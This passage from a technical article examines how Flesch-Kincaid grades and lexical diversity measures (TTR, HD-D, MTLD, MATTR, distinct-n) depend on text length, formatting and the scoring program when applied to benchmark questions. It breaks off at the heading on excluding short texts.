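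| At every line break | 5 | 4 | 6.6 |

The same words can score anywhere from the seventh grade to the end of high school, depending on how a program divides them into sentences. Labelling the answer options "A." instead of "A)" could lower a multiple-choice question's grade from 12.9 to 6.6, because a program that splits at every full stop would count five fragments, such as "oxygen B.", as sentences.

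The option letters also lower the grade, because they are one-syllable words and reduce the average number of syllables per word. Deleting them raises the grade from 12.9 to 13.5 if the item counts as one sentence, and from 6.6 to 8.5 if it counts as five.

Questions without a question mark cause a similar problem. A program that counts only end punctuation finds no sentences in "What is the capital of France" and has to treat the text as one sentence. If a researcher pools 100 such questions into one text, the program may treat all 600 words as a single sentence, which gives a grade of 234. Adding the question marks lowers the grade to 2.5.

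Tables and code have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the question "What does this program print?" comes before a block of code with 60 words or symbols and no end punctuation. If the code counts as one sentence, the average sentence length rises from 5 words to 32.5, which adds almost 11 grades. A full stop inside a name such as "os.path" can have the opposite effect by splitting one line of code into several sentences.

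These problems may affect published scores. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed Reading Ease for 1,560 questions, some with tables, from mock exams for financial analysts. Scores for the Level 1 questions, which average only 146 characters, had the widest spread, with a long tail below zero, while scores for the much longer Level 2 and 3 questions clustered around the mid-40s. Yao and colleagues attribute the tail to dense wording and complex sentences. Tables could also have contributed, since a text with 1.5 syllables per word scores below zero once its sentences average 79 words.

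### Numbers, abbreviations and equations

Under the 1975 rules, a word is anything with white space on both sides, including a number or symbol, and its syllables are those a reader would pronounce. "1918" is therefore one word of four syllables.

By these rules, "How many people lived in the U.S. in 1918?" has 9 words and 15 syllables, for a grade of 7.6. A program that ends a sentence after "U.S." gives 5.8. One that counts every number as one syllable gives 3.7, and one that does both gives 1.9.

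Grades for equations are even more sensitive, because spacing determines the number of words. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20 for x." has 8 words and 11 syllables when read aloud, so its grade is 3.8. Without the spaces, "3x+5=20" is one word, so the sentence has 4 words and the same 11 syllables, and its grade is 18.4. A program that counts any unpronounceable string as one syllable would give the second version a grade of −2.2.

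Many mathematics benchmarks store equations in LaTeX, a markup language in which a fraction begins with the command "\frac". A program may count such commands as English words unless the researcher removes them.

### How programs count syllables

Programs use several methods to count syllables:

- A pronouncing dictionary lists the sounds of each word. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) uses one from Carnegie Mellon University. This method is accurate for listed words but requires another rule for the rest, which often include rare names and technical terms.
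- The sonority method divides a word at its least resonant sounds. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) uses the version in NLTK, a Python language toolkit, and grades only the reading passages, which avoids the problem of answer options.
- Simple spelling rules count groups of vowels, sometimes ignoring a final "e". Such a rule finds three syllables in "likely" and one in "science", although both have two.

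Smiley's *Data on Writing about Data* tested seven online readability tools and found errors in their syllable counts. One tool counted three syllables in "likely", "rarely" and "someone", and five in "relatively". *scireadability*, a Python package based on the widely used textstat, aims to improve syllable counts for scientific terms and names. Some researchers write their own code instead, as *VESSI* did to avoid depending on a library.

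Small differences in syllable counts can noticeably change readability scores. Nagarajan scored the 150 artwork descriptions with a short script and again with textstat, whose syllable counts raised each model's average Reading Ease by about nine points. This increase corresponds to about 0.11 fewer syllables per word, which lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about 1.3. The difference is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the syllables, whereas Kincaid and colleagues reported that programs from 1969 were accurate to within 1 per cent.

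When Nagarajan recomputed the 150 original scores with the same archived script, 18 changed because of how the script handled apostrophes. The median change was 0.84 points and the largest was 6.72.

### Disagreement between programs

Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, measured the disagreement on ten health pages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Six programs computed the Flesch-Kincaid grade of each page before and after the researchers removed incomplete sentences and mid-sentence full stops.

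On seven of the ten original pages, the programs' highest and lowest grades were more than two grades apart. The gap was largest for a page on risk factors for diabetes, which scored 9.9 in one program and 20.4 in another. After the cleaning, that page's scores ranged from 11.0 to 12.2, and the largest gap on any page was 2.1 grades. Most of the disagreement therefore came from text layout rather than syllable counts.

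Cleaning is harder to justify for a benchmark. It removed between 4 and 25 per cent of each health page, and half of the pages lost more than 20 per cent. In a multiple-choice benchmark, removing incomplete sentences would remove most answer options and many of the questions, so the grade would describe only part of what a model has to read. Leaving everything in also has a drawback. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* keeps web addresses and bullet points in the answers it scores, and warns that the absolute values depend on the calculator.

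Using one program for every text solves only part of the problem, because the difference between two texts can still depend on the program. In Nagarajan's study, both programs scored Claude's descriptions about 10 to 13 points below those of the other two models, but all the descriptions were short, ordinary prose. The health pages varied more in layout. The program Readable gave the original diabetes page and a page on COVID-19 vaccines the same grade, 9.9, while Online Utility put them 7.8 grades apart. Once cleaned, the two pages were less than half a grade apart in both programs. A comparison between a benchmark of prose questions and one with tables or answer options could therefore depend as much on the choice of program as on the wording.

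## What mathematics says about the scores as text gets longer

### Heaps' law and the fall of TTR

New words become rarer as a text gets longer, because the words already used keep coming back and leave less room for others. Heaps' law, also known as Herdan's law, describes how the number of types grows with the number of tokens, N:

types = K × N^b

K and b are constants that differ between texts, and b lies between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by N gives the TTR:

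TTR = K × N^(b − 1)

Since b − 1 is negative, the TTR falls as N rises. With b = 0.6, a text ten times as long has about four times as many types, so its TTR is about 40 per cent of the shorter text's. At a hundred times the length, it is 16 per cent.

*Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez, 2024) tested the law on six collections of books, web pages and tweets in English, Spanish and Turkish, each with more than a billion words. It found values of b between 0.53 and 0.61. The TTR fell at rates that leave 35 to 42 per cent of its value after a tenfold increase in length. In collections of 1.8 billion words each, the TTR was higher for Turkish tweets (0.0074) than for English tweets (0.0016) because Turkish puts more grammatical information into each word and so has more word forms.

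Benchmarks are much smaller than this, and b tends to be higher in shorter texts. Kim (2023), in *Proper Interpretation of Heaps' and Zipf's Laws*, fitted an excerpt from *Moby-Dick* with K = 2.73 and b = 0.75. At that value of b, making a text ten times longer reduces its TTR to 56 per cent of what it was. *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) adds a term to the formula so that b can fall gradually with length. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts from about 100,000 to a billion words, which found that b never rose with length in any language.

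The law also fails at the beginning of a text. Kim's formula gives more types than tokens for any text under 56 words, which is impossible, so it cannot be used for a single short question.

Uncertainty about b makes it hard to correct a pooled TTR for length. Suppose one benchmark has 10,000 words and a TTR of 0.20, and another has 100,000 words and a TTR of 0.10. If b is 0.6, the smaller benchmark would have a TTR of 0.08 at 100,000 words, so the larger one has the more varied vocabulary. If b is 0.75, the smaller one would have a TTR of 0.11 and the ranking reverses.

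The exponent b also depends on how much the items have in common. Kim compared two lists of 20 academic article titles, one from a single field and one from randomly chosen fields. The mixed list had the higher exponent, 0.91, because nearly every title added new words. The lists are tiny, but a benchmark is also a list of short, separate texts, so its vocabulary should grow faster if its subjects are unrelated.

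A template can also produce a high exponent. If every question has the form "What is the population of Lyon?", with a new one-word town each time, each question adds six tokens and one type. The pooled TTR then levels off at one sixth, or 0.167. Prose that followed Kim's formula would drop below that figure at about 72,000 words, so beyond that length a single template with enough town names would have the higher pooled TTR.

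Heaps' law can still help to show whether a low pooled TTR is due to more than text length. The 10,000 machine-written fables in *TF1-EN-3M* average 325 words and have an average TTR of 0.452. Pooling them multiplies the length by 10,000, which would lower the TTR to about 0.011 if b were 0.6. The actual pooled TTR is about 0.0035, which would require a b of 0.47. This is lower than any exponent that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues measured, so the fables probably share an unusually small vocabulary.

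### Why pairs of words repeat more slowly

The unique-bigram ratio starts near 1 and stays there longer than the TTR, because individual words tend to repeat sooner than pairs of words. "The" soon recurs in almost any English text, but usually with a different word after it.

The unique-bigram ratio also has a lower limit that depends on the TTR. Every type, except possibly the one that opens the text, is the second word of at least one bigram. A text with T types and N tokens thus has at least T − 1 distinct bigrams out of N − 1, so its unique-bigram ratio can never be much below its TTR. This limit confirms that Huang and colleagues did not average their distinct-2 of 0.223 over requests in the same way as their TTR of 0.753, because such an average would have to be above 0.7 for requests of ten words or more.

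Pairs occur more evenly than single words, which helps explain the slower fall. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. According to *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018), the law generally holds for sequences of words too, but their frequency declines less steeply with rank. No pair makes up as large a share of a text as "the" does, and new pairs keep appearing for longer than new words do.

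In the *Moby-Dick* excerpt, Kim found an exponent of 0.89 for word pairs. A tenfold increase in length would therefore reduce the unique-bigram ratio to 78 per cent of its original value, compared with 56 per cent for the TTR. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) treats the exponent for pairs as approximately 1 in collections of up to a billion words, which would mean that the ratio hardly falls. But even a small shortfall from 1 has a large effect when the increase in length is large. With an exponent of 0.89, making a text a thousand times as long would reduce the ratio to 47 per cent of its original value.

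Vocabulary size also limits the number of distinct pairs, since T types can form at most T² of them. A program that writes questions from a list of 500 words can produce at most 250,000 distinct pairs, so the ratio must fall once the benchmark is much longer than that.

### Random samples and HD-D

Researchers can remove the effect of length by comparing samples of the same size. In the urn model, all the tokens of a text go into an imaginary urn, and a researcher draws n of them at random without replacement. The researcher can calculate the expected number of types in the sample from how often each type occurs in the text.

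For a type that occurs f times among N tokens, the probability that the sample misses it is C(N − f, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One minus this is the probability that the type appears at least once. Adding these probabilities for all types gives the expected number of types, and dividing by n gives HD-D:

HD-D = (1/n) × sum over all types of [1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)]

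In "of the people by the people for the people", "the" and "people" occur three times each and the other three words once each. A random sample of three tokens has a 1 − 20/84, or 0.762, probability of containing "the", and the same probability of containing "people". For each of the other words, the probability is 3/9. The expected number of types is therefore 2 × 0.762 + 3 × 0.333, or 2.52, and dividing by 3 gives an HD-D of 0.841 for n = 3. HD-D is 0.917 for n = 2, and for n = 9 it equals the ordinary TTR, 0.556.

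This decline doesn't depend on Heaps' law. As long as some word repeats, each further draw is less likely than the last to produce a new type, so the expected TTR of a random sample falls as the sample grows. HD-D avoids the problem by using a fixed sample size, usually 42 tokens.

On a short item, HD-D tells us little more than the TTR. The 43-word question about a farmer's apples and pears has a TTR of 0.581 and an HD-D of 0.587. The two scores are close because a sample of 42 tokens leaves out only one word. A text shorter than 42 tokens is too short to sample this way.

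On a pooled benchmark, HD-D depends almost entirely on the relative frequencies of words. This keeps it stable as the text grows, but it also makes HD-D, like MTLD, poor at detecting duplicates. Adding a second copy of every item leaves the relative frequencies the same, so HD-D hardly changes.

The user must also choose a sample size, and that choice can change which of two texts scores higher. Suppose texts A and B each have 100 tokens. Text A has one word repeated 50 times and 50 words that occur once, while text B has 25 words that occur four times each. With samples of ten tokens, HD-D is 0.60 for A and 0.87 for B. With samples of 60, it is 0.52 for A and 0.41 for B. Scores from small samples mainly reflect how evenly a text uses its common words, while scores from larger samples reflect how many rare words it has. Bestgen calls this sensitivity to sample size a second length problem,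 which language-learning researchers have almost never examined.

### Expectation-adjusted distinct-n

In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), Liu, Sabour and colleagues proposed a related correction for distinct-n. They divide the number of distinct words by the number expected in a text of that length, instead of by the length itself.

The expected number should ideally reflect how often each word occurs in the language. Liu and colleagues found no efficient way to compute this, and the result would differ from one kind of text to another. They therefore assume that the writer draws every word with equal probability from a vocabulary of V words. The chance that a given word never appears in N draws is ((V − 1)/V)^N, so the adjusted score is:

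adjusted distinct = types / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N])

Like the urn model, this calculation adds up each word's chance of appearing, but it uses equal frequencies instead of the text's own and puts each word back after the draw. Liu and colleagues assume that the true expected number of distinct words grows approximately in proportion to the number calculated this way. They suggest V = 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT.

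Heaps' law shows how far the correction can work. The following figures are for an invented benchmark with 2,000 types in 10,000 tokens and b = 0.6:

| Tokens | Types | TTR | Expected types under equal probabilities | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 502 | 0.50 | 984 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 8,527 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 7,962 | 0.08 | 29,369 | 0.27 |

At 1,000 tokens the equal-probability writer would almost never repeat a word, so the adjusted score is close to the TTR and falls with it. Once the text is much longer than the vocabulary, the divisor levels off at V while new types keep appearing, so the score rises. In this example the score stops falling and starts to rise at about 29,000 tokens, and it changes little near that point. Liu and colleagues found that the adjusted score stayed steady as responses got longer in most of their data. They scored 2,000 responses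 at a time, so responses of 10 to 15 words would give 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The size of the sets they tested may therefore partly explain the stability.

The adjusted score did decline with text length on Twitter data. Liu and colleagues suggest that Twitter's limit on message length pushes people to say more in fewer words. They advise researchers to check whether the score changes with text length on their own kind of data before using it.

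For pairs of words, the correction can have almost no effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets V for sequences of n words to the vocabulary size raised to the power n. With BERT's vocabulary, that gives about 930 million possible pairs, so the expected number of repeats in a text with 100,000 pairs is only about five. The adjusted score is then practically the same as ordinary distinct-2 and falls with length in the same way.

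### Why MTLD is less exposed

MTLD fixes the ratio, at 0.72, and measures the number of words it takes to get there. Under Heaps' law, the length n of a factor is the value at which K × n^(b − 1) equals 0.72:

n = (K / 0.72)^(1 / (1 − b))

This formula doesn't include the total length of the text. Heaps' law is inaccurate over stretches this short, but the conclusion holds without it because the count restarts with each factor. The number of words needed to reach 0.72 therefore does not depend on how much text follows.

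MTLD's stability as text gets longer depends on one stretch of the text being much like another. If a benchmark's later items come from a more repetitive source, its MTLD falls as the benchmark grows. The MTLD of a combined text can also differ from the average of its parts' scores. For example, a 9,000-word text with 90-word factors has 100 factors, and one with 30-word factors has 300. Joined, they have 18,000 words and 400 factors, for an MTLD of 45, while the average of their separate scores is 60.

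This arithmetic weakens the inference in *PSI-Bench* that simulated patients share vocabulary if their joined conversations score lower than the separate conversations do on average. If the conversations are of similar length, the joined score would be lower whenever some conversations are more repetitive than others, even if no two patients had a word in common.

Short texts are a separate problem because most of their words fall in the remainder. A pass through a text usually stops partway through a factor, with about half a factor left over. If factors average 80 words, the remainder is around 40 words, which is 0.4 per cent of a 10,000-word text and 10 per cent of a 400-word text. A 20-word question would usually be all remainder.

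The score for such a question is extrapolated from one or two repeated words, and the number of repeats is largely due to chance. Suppose any two words in the question have a one in a hundred chance of being the same. Twenty words form 190 pairs, so the question would contain about two repeats on average. One repeat would be about as likely as two, although the second repeat halves the MTLD. About one question in seven would have no repeats and therefore no score.

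### What the Flesch-Kincaid grade of a long text converges to

Words per sentence and syllables per word are both averages that settle as a text grows, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade has no built-in tendency to fall with length. A common remedy for unstable grades is therefore to score more text. Ehara proves a theorem about what the grade settles to for texts that follow a topic model.

A topic model is a statistical description of a collection of documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. The model generates a document by drawing words at random from that mixture. Ehara adds a token that marks the end of a sentence, so each topic also has its own typical sentence length.

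Under these assumptions, the grade depends on only two rates. One is e, the probability that a token is a sentence boundary. The other is s, the average number of syllables per token, with boundaries counting as zero. As the document gets longer, its grade converges to:

0.39 × (1 − e)/e + 11.8 × s/(1 − e) − 15.59

Here (1 − e)/e is the number of words per sentence and s/(1 − e) is the number of syllables per word. The proof uses the law of large numbers, by which observed proportions approach the underlying probabilities. The topic mixture determines both rates and therefore the grade, but the mixture cannot be recovered from the grade because many mixtures have the same two rates.

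The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much text. In Ehara's simulations, based on 60 documents, the grade's standard deviation fell to half a grade at about 5,700 tokens. By the same rule, the standard deviation for a pooled benchmark of 20,000 tokens would be about a quarter of a grade, and for a 57-token item it would be five grades. The true figure for the item would be higher, because the rule considerably understates the variation below about 200 tokens.

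Readability scores settle more slowly for texts with long sentences because there are fewer sentences to average. A 2,000-word text contains 200 sentences if they average ten words, but only 50 if they average forty. Under the model, random variation in sentence length alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.3 grades in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Ehara proves the 1/√N rate only for words drawn independently, but in real prose long sentences tend to occur near other long sentences, which makes the error larger.

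Ehara also shows that a text that mixes two topics does not necessarily get the average of the topics' grades. Suppose a benchmark combines simple stories, with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, and legal questions, with 40 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word. The stories have a grade of 3.7 and the legal questions a grade of 20.1, for an average of 11.9. If the two parts have equal numbers of words, the pooled text has 16 words per sentence and a grade of 8.3. If they have equal numbers of sentences, the legal questions contribute four times as many words as the stories, and the pooled grade is 13.3.

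A pooled grade for a benchmark is therefore hard to interpret even when there is enough text to make it precise. It can change when the benchmark's developers add more questions on one subject, even if they write the questions on each subject as before. In a 50-topic model that Ehara fitted to the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, the 13 main topics had implied sentence lengths from 9.6 to 46.7 words. Dialogue and narrative had the shortest sentences, and government, technical and mathematical prose had the longest. Two benchmarks could therefore have different grades just because they contain different shares of mathematics.

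Ehara tested how strongly vocabulary predicts the grade of real texts by dividing each document in two. A topic model fitted to other documents estimated the topic mixture of the first half from its content words, without sentence boundaries or common function words. Ehara then used this mixture to predict the measured grade of the second half. The correlation between predicted and measured grades was 0.779 for the 500 Brown documents, which have about 2,000 words each, and 0.884 for 3,021 written texts from the British National Corpus (BNC), which have a median length of about 31,000 words. The measured grade of the first half was a somewhat better predictor, with correlations of 0.880 for Brown and 0.943 for the BNC.

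Much of what carries over from one half of a document to the other is word length, so the topic model may be more elaborate than necessary. On Brown, the average number of syllables in the first half's content words predicted the second half's grade as well as the topic model did, with a correlation of 0.784. Adding the topic prediction to this average and the document's genre raised the explained variation only from 66.0 to 66.1 per cent. On the BNC, it rose from 78.5 to 81.0 per cent, but one of five versions of the model showed no gain.

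Ehara cautions that none of this shows that the grade fails to measure readability. Vocabulary may reflect real difficulty; for example, a text may be easier to read because it uses words that children know. Topics in such a model also capture genre and style, not just subject matter, so the correlations can't separate their effects. The study includes no reader judgements, which would be needed to tell whether texts with higher grades are harder to read.

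## Resampling experiments on text length

The urn model assumes that words come in random order, but writers stay on one subject for a while and then move to another. To test the measures on real prose, researchers shorten a text to several lengths and score each version. A measure that doesn't depend on length should give the same score every time. It should also rank a set of texts in the same order at every length, since most studies use the scores to compare texts.

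### Dividing texts into segments

In the most common design, parallel sampling, a researcher cuts every text to the same length, such as 240 words, and scores each text as a whole. The researcher then divides each text into halves, thirds and quarters and averages the scores for each segment size, so all the averages cover the same words. "Of the people by the people for the people" has a TTR of 0.556 as a whole, but each third of it contains three different words, so the average for the thirds is 1.0.

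McCarthy and Jarvis, in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010), tested MTLD on two collections of texts. They compared it with TTR, HD-D, vocd-D (an older approximation of HD-D), and the Maas and Yule's K formulas. MTLD was the only measure that did not vary with text length. McCarthy and Jarvis considered thresholds from 0.66 to 0.75 usable and advised against scoring texts of fewer than about 100 tokens.

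In 2021, Fred Zenker and Kristopher Kyle tested shorter texts by dividing 4,542 essays by learners of English into sections of 50 to 200 words, in steps of five, and comparing nine measures. According to the summary by Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, MATTR was the most stable, while TTR and two transformations of it, Root TTR and Log TTR, were the least stable. Root TTR divides the number of types by the square root of the number of tokens, which overcorrects, so the score rises with length. If vocabulary follows Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.75, a text ten times as long has a Root TTR 78 per cent higher.

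MATTR is stable partly because of this design. With a 50-word window, the MATTR of a 200-word text is the mean TTR of 151 windows. The average for its four 50-word sections is the mean TTR of four of those windows. Both figures describe stretches of 50 words, so the length of the text has little effect on the average.

### Four ways of shortening a text

Bestgen objects that parallel sampling keeps all the words but separates many of them from their repetitions. With samples of three tokens, HD-D is 0.841 for the whole nine-word phrase but 1.0 for each third, because "the people" recurs between the thirds and never within one. Parallel sampling therefore makes a global measure look sensitive to length when the measure is only reflecting repetition over long distances.

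Bestgen compared parallel sampling with three alternatives:

- **Random sampling:** shuffle all the words and score the first half, third or quarter of them.
- **Ordered random sampling:** take the same random words but return them to their original order, which gives the text with random gaps.
- **Alternating token sampling:** choose one word at random from every two, three or four consecutive words, so that the sample covers the text evenly.

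The test used two sets of essays by learners of English. One had 188 essays by Asian learners, each cut to 240 tokens, and the other had 223 essays by French, German and Spanish speakers, each cut to 400. The shortest samples were 60 tokens in the first set and 100 in the second. For each of the three alternative methods, Bestgen averaged the scores of 10,000 samples at each length below the full 240 or 400 tokens.

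Earlier studies usually tested whether the average score differed significantly between lengths, and treated a non-significant result as evidence that length had no effect. Bestgen shows, using MATTR on the 188 essays, that this test can miss considerable changes in individual scores and can also flag negligible ones. Under parallel sampling, the average rose from 0.7740 at 60 tokens to 0.7753 at 240, which was not significant (p = 0.67), but many essays' scores changed considerably and some essays changed places in the ranking. Under random sampling, each essay's score hardly moved, but a fall in the average from 0.7803 to 0.7802 was significant (p = 0.03).

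Bestgen instead used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts rather than between lengths of the same text. A value of 1 means that each text's score is the same at every length.

The measures fell into two groups. The group that did very badly contained TTR, three transformations of it, and a version of TTR based on random samples of 50 tokens drawn with replacement. In a short text, sampling with replacement often draws the same occurrence of a word twice, which lowers the score.

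Measures that reduce every text to a common length did much better. The coefficient for HD-D was at least 0.9993 with all three alternative methods on both sets of essays. For MATTR, MTLD and two similar local measures, it was almost always above 0.90. Their scores did not generally rise or fall with length, but some texts still changed rank. MATTR did slightly better than MTLD, which was weakest when the words were in random order. A third set of texts, in which learners retold a scene from a Chaplin film aloud, led to the same conclusions.

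HD-D was almost certain to stay stable, because it is the expected TTR of a random sample, and a random sample of a random sample is still a random sample of the original text. Bestgen acknowledges that random sampling can only confirm the stability of such a measure. MATTR and MTLD have no such guarantee, so it is more informative that they also stayed fairly stable.

Averaging 10,000 samples also removes most of the effect of chance, but a researcher who scores one short text can't do this. A 50-word text with a TTR of 0.78 contains 11 repeated words, and two more or fewer would change the score by 0.04, about the standard deviation between the 188 essays. The ranking of single short texts can therefore depend largely on chance, even with a measure that has no length bias.

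### Why studies disagree about HD-D

Other researchers have concluded that HD-D does depend on length. In a 2007 study, McCarthy and Jarvis scored the first 50 tokens of 141 texts, then gradually extended the extract to the first 200. The average HD-D dipped slightly, then rose steadily. Bestgen repeated the procedure on the 188 essays and found a similar average curve, but the scores of some essays rose while those of others fell. Each extension adds new text, so the score can change because the essay becomes more or less varied as it goes on.

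Kyle and colleagues also found that the D family of measures, which includes vocd-D and HD-D, was unreliable across text lengths in interviews with 1,281 Japanese learners of English. Their results supported using MATTR and MTLD instead.

Much of the disagreement depends on how a text is shortened, because HD-D corrects for the number of words in a sample but not for the range of subjects in it. If a benchmark's developers choose 200 of their 2,000 items at random, the pooled HD-D should hardly change. If they take the first 200 and these all concern chemistry, HD-D will probably be lower, because the smaller set has a narrower vocabulary. Random sampling resembles the first case, and parallel sampling resembles the second.

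### Dependence on the window or threshold

All the measures that did well require the user to choose a setting: a sample size for HD-D, a window size for MATTR and a threshold for MTLD. The second length problem that Bestgen identifies in HD-D therefore affects MATTR and MTLD too.

Changing the window length can reverse how two texts rank on MATTR. Suppose text A has 20 different words, each written twice in a row, and text B is a sequence of ten different words repeated four times. Both have 40 tokens. With a ten-word window, MATTR is about 0.55 for A and 1.0 for B, because B's repeats are ten words apart and never fall in the same window. With a 40-word window, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25.

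To measure the effect on real texts, Bestgen scored the full essays at ten settings of each measure. MTLD's threshold ran from 0.66 to 0.75, the range McCarthy and Jarvis considered usable. For the other measures, the sample or window ran from 24 to 240 tokens in the shorter essays and from 40 to 400 in the longer ones. Because the average score changes with the setting, the coefficient this time measured only whether the essays kept their relative positions.

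The best coefficients barely exceeded 0.90. HD-D was the least sensitive to the setting overall, followed by MATTR and MTLD, but with every measure, changing the setting changed the ranking of some essays. Bestgen cites a common standard for tests used in important decisions, under which 0.90 is the minimum and 0.95 is desirable. By that standard, the usual practice of reporting one setting is only just adequate. The comparison also probably favoured MTLD, because its proposers had already judged the whole range of thresholds acceptable.

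MTLD scores varied most for the most diverse essays. Their factors are long, so each essay contains only a few, and the incomplete factor at the end has a large influence on the score.

The effect on a study's conclusions may be smaller than the changes in rank suggest. Bestgen also correlated each score with the essays' quality ratings. In the shorter essays, the correlation for MTLD was 0.242 with a threshold of 0.70, 0.296 with 0.71 and 0.320 with 0.75. Across five measures and both sets of essays, however, the difference between the highest and lowest correlation was statistically significant in only two of ten cases. The risk is greater when ranking two benchmarks, because a single change of order reverses the result.

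Bestgen suggests computing HD-D at several sample sizes and checking that the conclusion holds. Another option is to set the sample size to the length of the shortest text, which gives rare words as much influence as possible. That would work poorly for benchmark items scored separately. If the shortest question had 12 words, every item's score would depend on samples of 12 words, in which common words dominate.

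### A reversal between newspapers and literature

A study of Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, shows a change of rank on a much larger scale. Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature*, compared 844 million words of news with 103 million words of literature. They calculated the TTR of chunks of many sizes. The table gives the average as a percentage, with the standard deviation between chunks where it is not zero:

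| Tokens per chunk | Literature | News |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.1 ± 5.7 | 75.3 ± 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 20.1 ± 5.1 | 24.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.7 ± 3.9 | 10.1 ± 0.04 |
| 10,000,000 | 6.1 ± 1.5 | 4.0 ± 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

News has a higher TTR than literature at 1,000 tokens but a lower one at a million. The difference at a million is about half a percentage point, and chunks of literature vary by about four points, so the exact length at which literature overtakes news is uncertain. At 100 million tokens, literature's TTR is more than twice that of news. From a million tokens upwards, the figures correspond to a Heaps exponent of about 0.76 for literature and 0.60 for news.

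A likely explanation is that 1,000 words of news can cover several unrelated stories, while 1,000 words of a novel stay with the same characters and setting. Over millions of words, newspapers return to the same institutions and events, but each new literary work adds vocabulary. Another count in Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya's study supports this. Ten million tokens of literature drawn at random contained 802,984 types, a TTR of 8.0 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for chunks. For news, the two methods gave almost the same TTR. Chunks of literature therefore seem to have a narrower vocabulary than literature as a whole.

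Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya interpret the large-sample results as evidence that literature is lexically richer. The small-sample results are just as valid, but they describe variety over a shorter stretch of text. Comparing two benchmarks at 10,000 words each would be fair for that length, but their ranking might change at 100,000 words.

As the sample grew from a tenth of each collection to all of it, the unique-bigram ratio fell steadily, from 64.9 to 47.1 per cent for literature and from 43.5 to 26.8 per cent for news. The decline for news was steeper than expected from the exponent for word pairs in *Moby-Dick*. The tenfold increase in sample size left 61 per cent of the original ratio, compared with a predicted 78 per cent.

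These figures also show how samples of unequal size can exaggerate a difference. Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya report that literature's ratio is about 76 per cent higher than that of news, but they compare 103 million words of literature with 844 million words of news. Four-fifths of the literature, about 82 million words, has a ratio of 49.1 per cent, while a tenth of the news, about 84 million words, has a ratio of 43.5 per cent. At these nearly equal sizes, literature's ratio is only 13 per cent higher.

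### Minimum lengths and benchmark items

McCarthy and Jarvis's advice of about 100 tokens applies to MTLD, and a small 2012 study by Rie Koizumi and Yo In'nami supports it. The study used parallel sampling on spoken responses from 38 people, and Kyle and colleagues report that MTLD stabilised at 100 words. Zenker and Kyle's results support a lower limit for MATTR, which was stable from 50 to 200 words. But 50 words was the shortest length they tested, and at that length MATTR with the usual 50-word window is the same as TTR.

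The average question in PoVisLE falls below both limits, and the average question in BioMol-MQA meets only the lower one. Items that include a reading passage may exceed 100 tokens, but then the score mostly describes the passage. For short questions, these experiments support only scores computed on pooled questions.

Even the lower limit may not apply to complete questions. A 50-word section of an essay is part of a longer argument, while a 50-word test question is a complete text with its own opening and request. Bestgen notes that none of the four sampling methods produces a real text, and suggests comparing complete essays of different lengths on the same topic. In a similar experiment for benchmarks, people would write short and long versions of the same question.

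### Equal-size samples

The simplest remedy is to compare texts of the same length. In a 2013 study of learners of French, Treffers-Daller found that the measures still depended on segment size and concluded that constant text length was the safest option. *Back to Basics* (Treffers-Daller and colleagues, 2018) took a section of fixed length from the middle of each essay and counted its types. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) re-examines this method. A section taken from the middle of a benchmark item could omit the question at the end.

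Researchers usually take random samples from pooled texts. For example, Guo and colleagues draw 40,000 sequences of words of each length from each model's output. They chose a global ratio over a moving average because a moving average can miss repetition between distant outputs.

Random sampling has a similar weakness, because it can separate a phrase from its repetitions. Suppose a collection has 1.2 million word pairs and one of them occurs ten times. A random sample of 40,000 pairs would include it more than once only about 4 per cent of the time. Moderately common phrases, such as the opening of a template used for ten questions, would mostly look unique. Sampling complete items would keep each template intact, but the number of templates sampled would still depend on the sample size.

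Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGEN*, use a larger sample. Their dataset, MGen, contains general statements such as "ravens are black". They compare it with two similar datasets by drawing sentences from each of the three until each sample reaches a million model tokens. The MGen sample has 396,923 distinct word pairs, compared with 308,320 and 193,618 in the others. Since the samples are equal in size, the raw counts can be compared directly.

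But MGen's sentences often contain extra clauses, which Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suspect could inflate these counts. So they also took 200,000 sentences from each dataset and counted only the main subject nouns, verbs and objects, as lemmas. MGen again scored highest, with 18,836 different subjects compared with 14,445 and 12,120 in the other two datasets. This limits the effect of sentence length because each sentence contributes at most three words, however long it is. The method is harder to apply to a benchmark item with a passage, a question and four answer options, which has no equally obvious set of main words to count.

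Samples with equal numbers of words can also contain very different numbers of items. Ten thousand words would cover about 535 questions of PoVisLE's average length, but only 150 of BioMol-MQA's. The PoVisLE sample would have more than three times as many question openings, and so more chances to repeat phrases such as "What is the". Matching the number of items instead would give the benchmark with longer questions more words and so, other things being equal, a lower TTR.

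### Excluding short texts

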